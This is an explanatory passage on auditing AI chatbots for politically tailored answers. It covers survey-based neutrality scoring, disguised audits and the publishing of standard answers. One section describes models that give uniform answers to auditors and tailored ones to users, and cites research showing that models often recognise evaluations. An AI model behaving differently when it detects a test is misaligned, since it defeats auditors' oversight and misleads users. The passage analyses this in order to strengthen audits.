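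Questions of value have no correct answer to score against. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes surveying people on each side and asking whether an answer represents their view fairly. The developer would then choose the answer with the highest approval from its least satisfied side. An answer approved by 65 per cent of one side and 60 per cent of the other would be better than one approved by 90 and 40 per cent. Everyone could then get the same text. This would be a poor way to settle factual questions such as the crash figures, since people can think a false account is fair.

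### Models that behave well only when tested

A model may also give uniform answers to an auditor and tailored ones to everyone else, even if no one intended to cheat. If a developer trains for uniformity on prompts that begin "As a conservative Republican", the model may learn to stop tailoring its answers when that phrase appears but still tailor them when a user's politics show only in the way they write.

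Models can often recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the evaluation as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models are probably better at this.

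An auditor can make tests harder to spot by using messages that people have donated from real conversations and changing only the stored profile or one remark. It also helps to keep the questions secret, replace them regularly, and test the consumer app as well as the interface for programmers, since Klem and Peters found that the two can behave differently. An auditor could measure how much tailoring an obvious test misses by running a disguised version beside it. If the excess is 1 point in the obvious test and 5 points in the disguised one, the obvious test is missing most of the tailoring.

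The developer is in the best position to run the disguised version. It could take a random sample of factual questions that users have asked, generate a second answer to each using the profile of a user with opposing views, and let outside auditors inspect the method and the totals without reading anyone's chats. The auditors would still have to trust that the sample was random, unless they could draw it themselves.

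### Answers that people can compare

A developer could also publish its model's standard answers to common factual questions, with the date, model version and sources. Ruth could then compare her reply with the published answer and send Tom a link to the same text.

Publishing the model's answer also lets ordinary users check whether they get the same one. Suppose the model gives a tailored answer to 5 per cent of the people who ask about the cameras. If 100 people compare their answers with the published one, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one of them got a tailored answer. Few users will check, but if one in 1,000 does, a million users would still produce about 1,000 checks and around 50 discrepancies.

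No developer can publish an answer to every question, so people also need to be able to share the answers they get. A link to a reply would be much more useful than a screenshot if it listed the model version, the custom instructions and any memories the model had used, with private details removed. A button that generates the answer again without personalization would let Ruth test OpenAI's promise for herself. She would need to press it several times, because answers also vary by chance.
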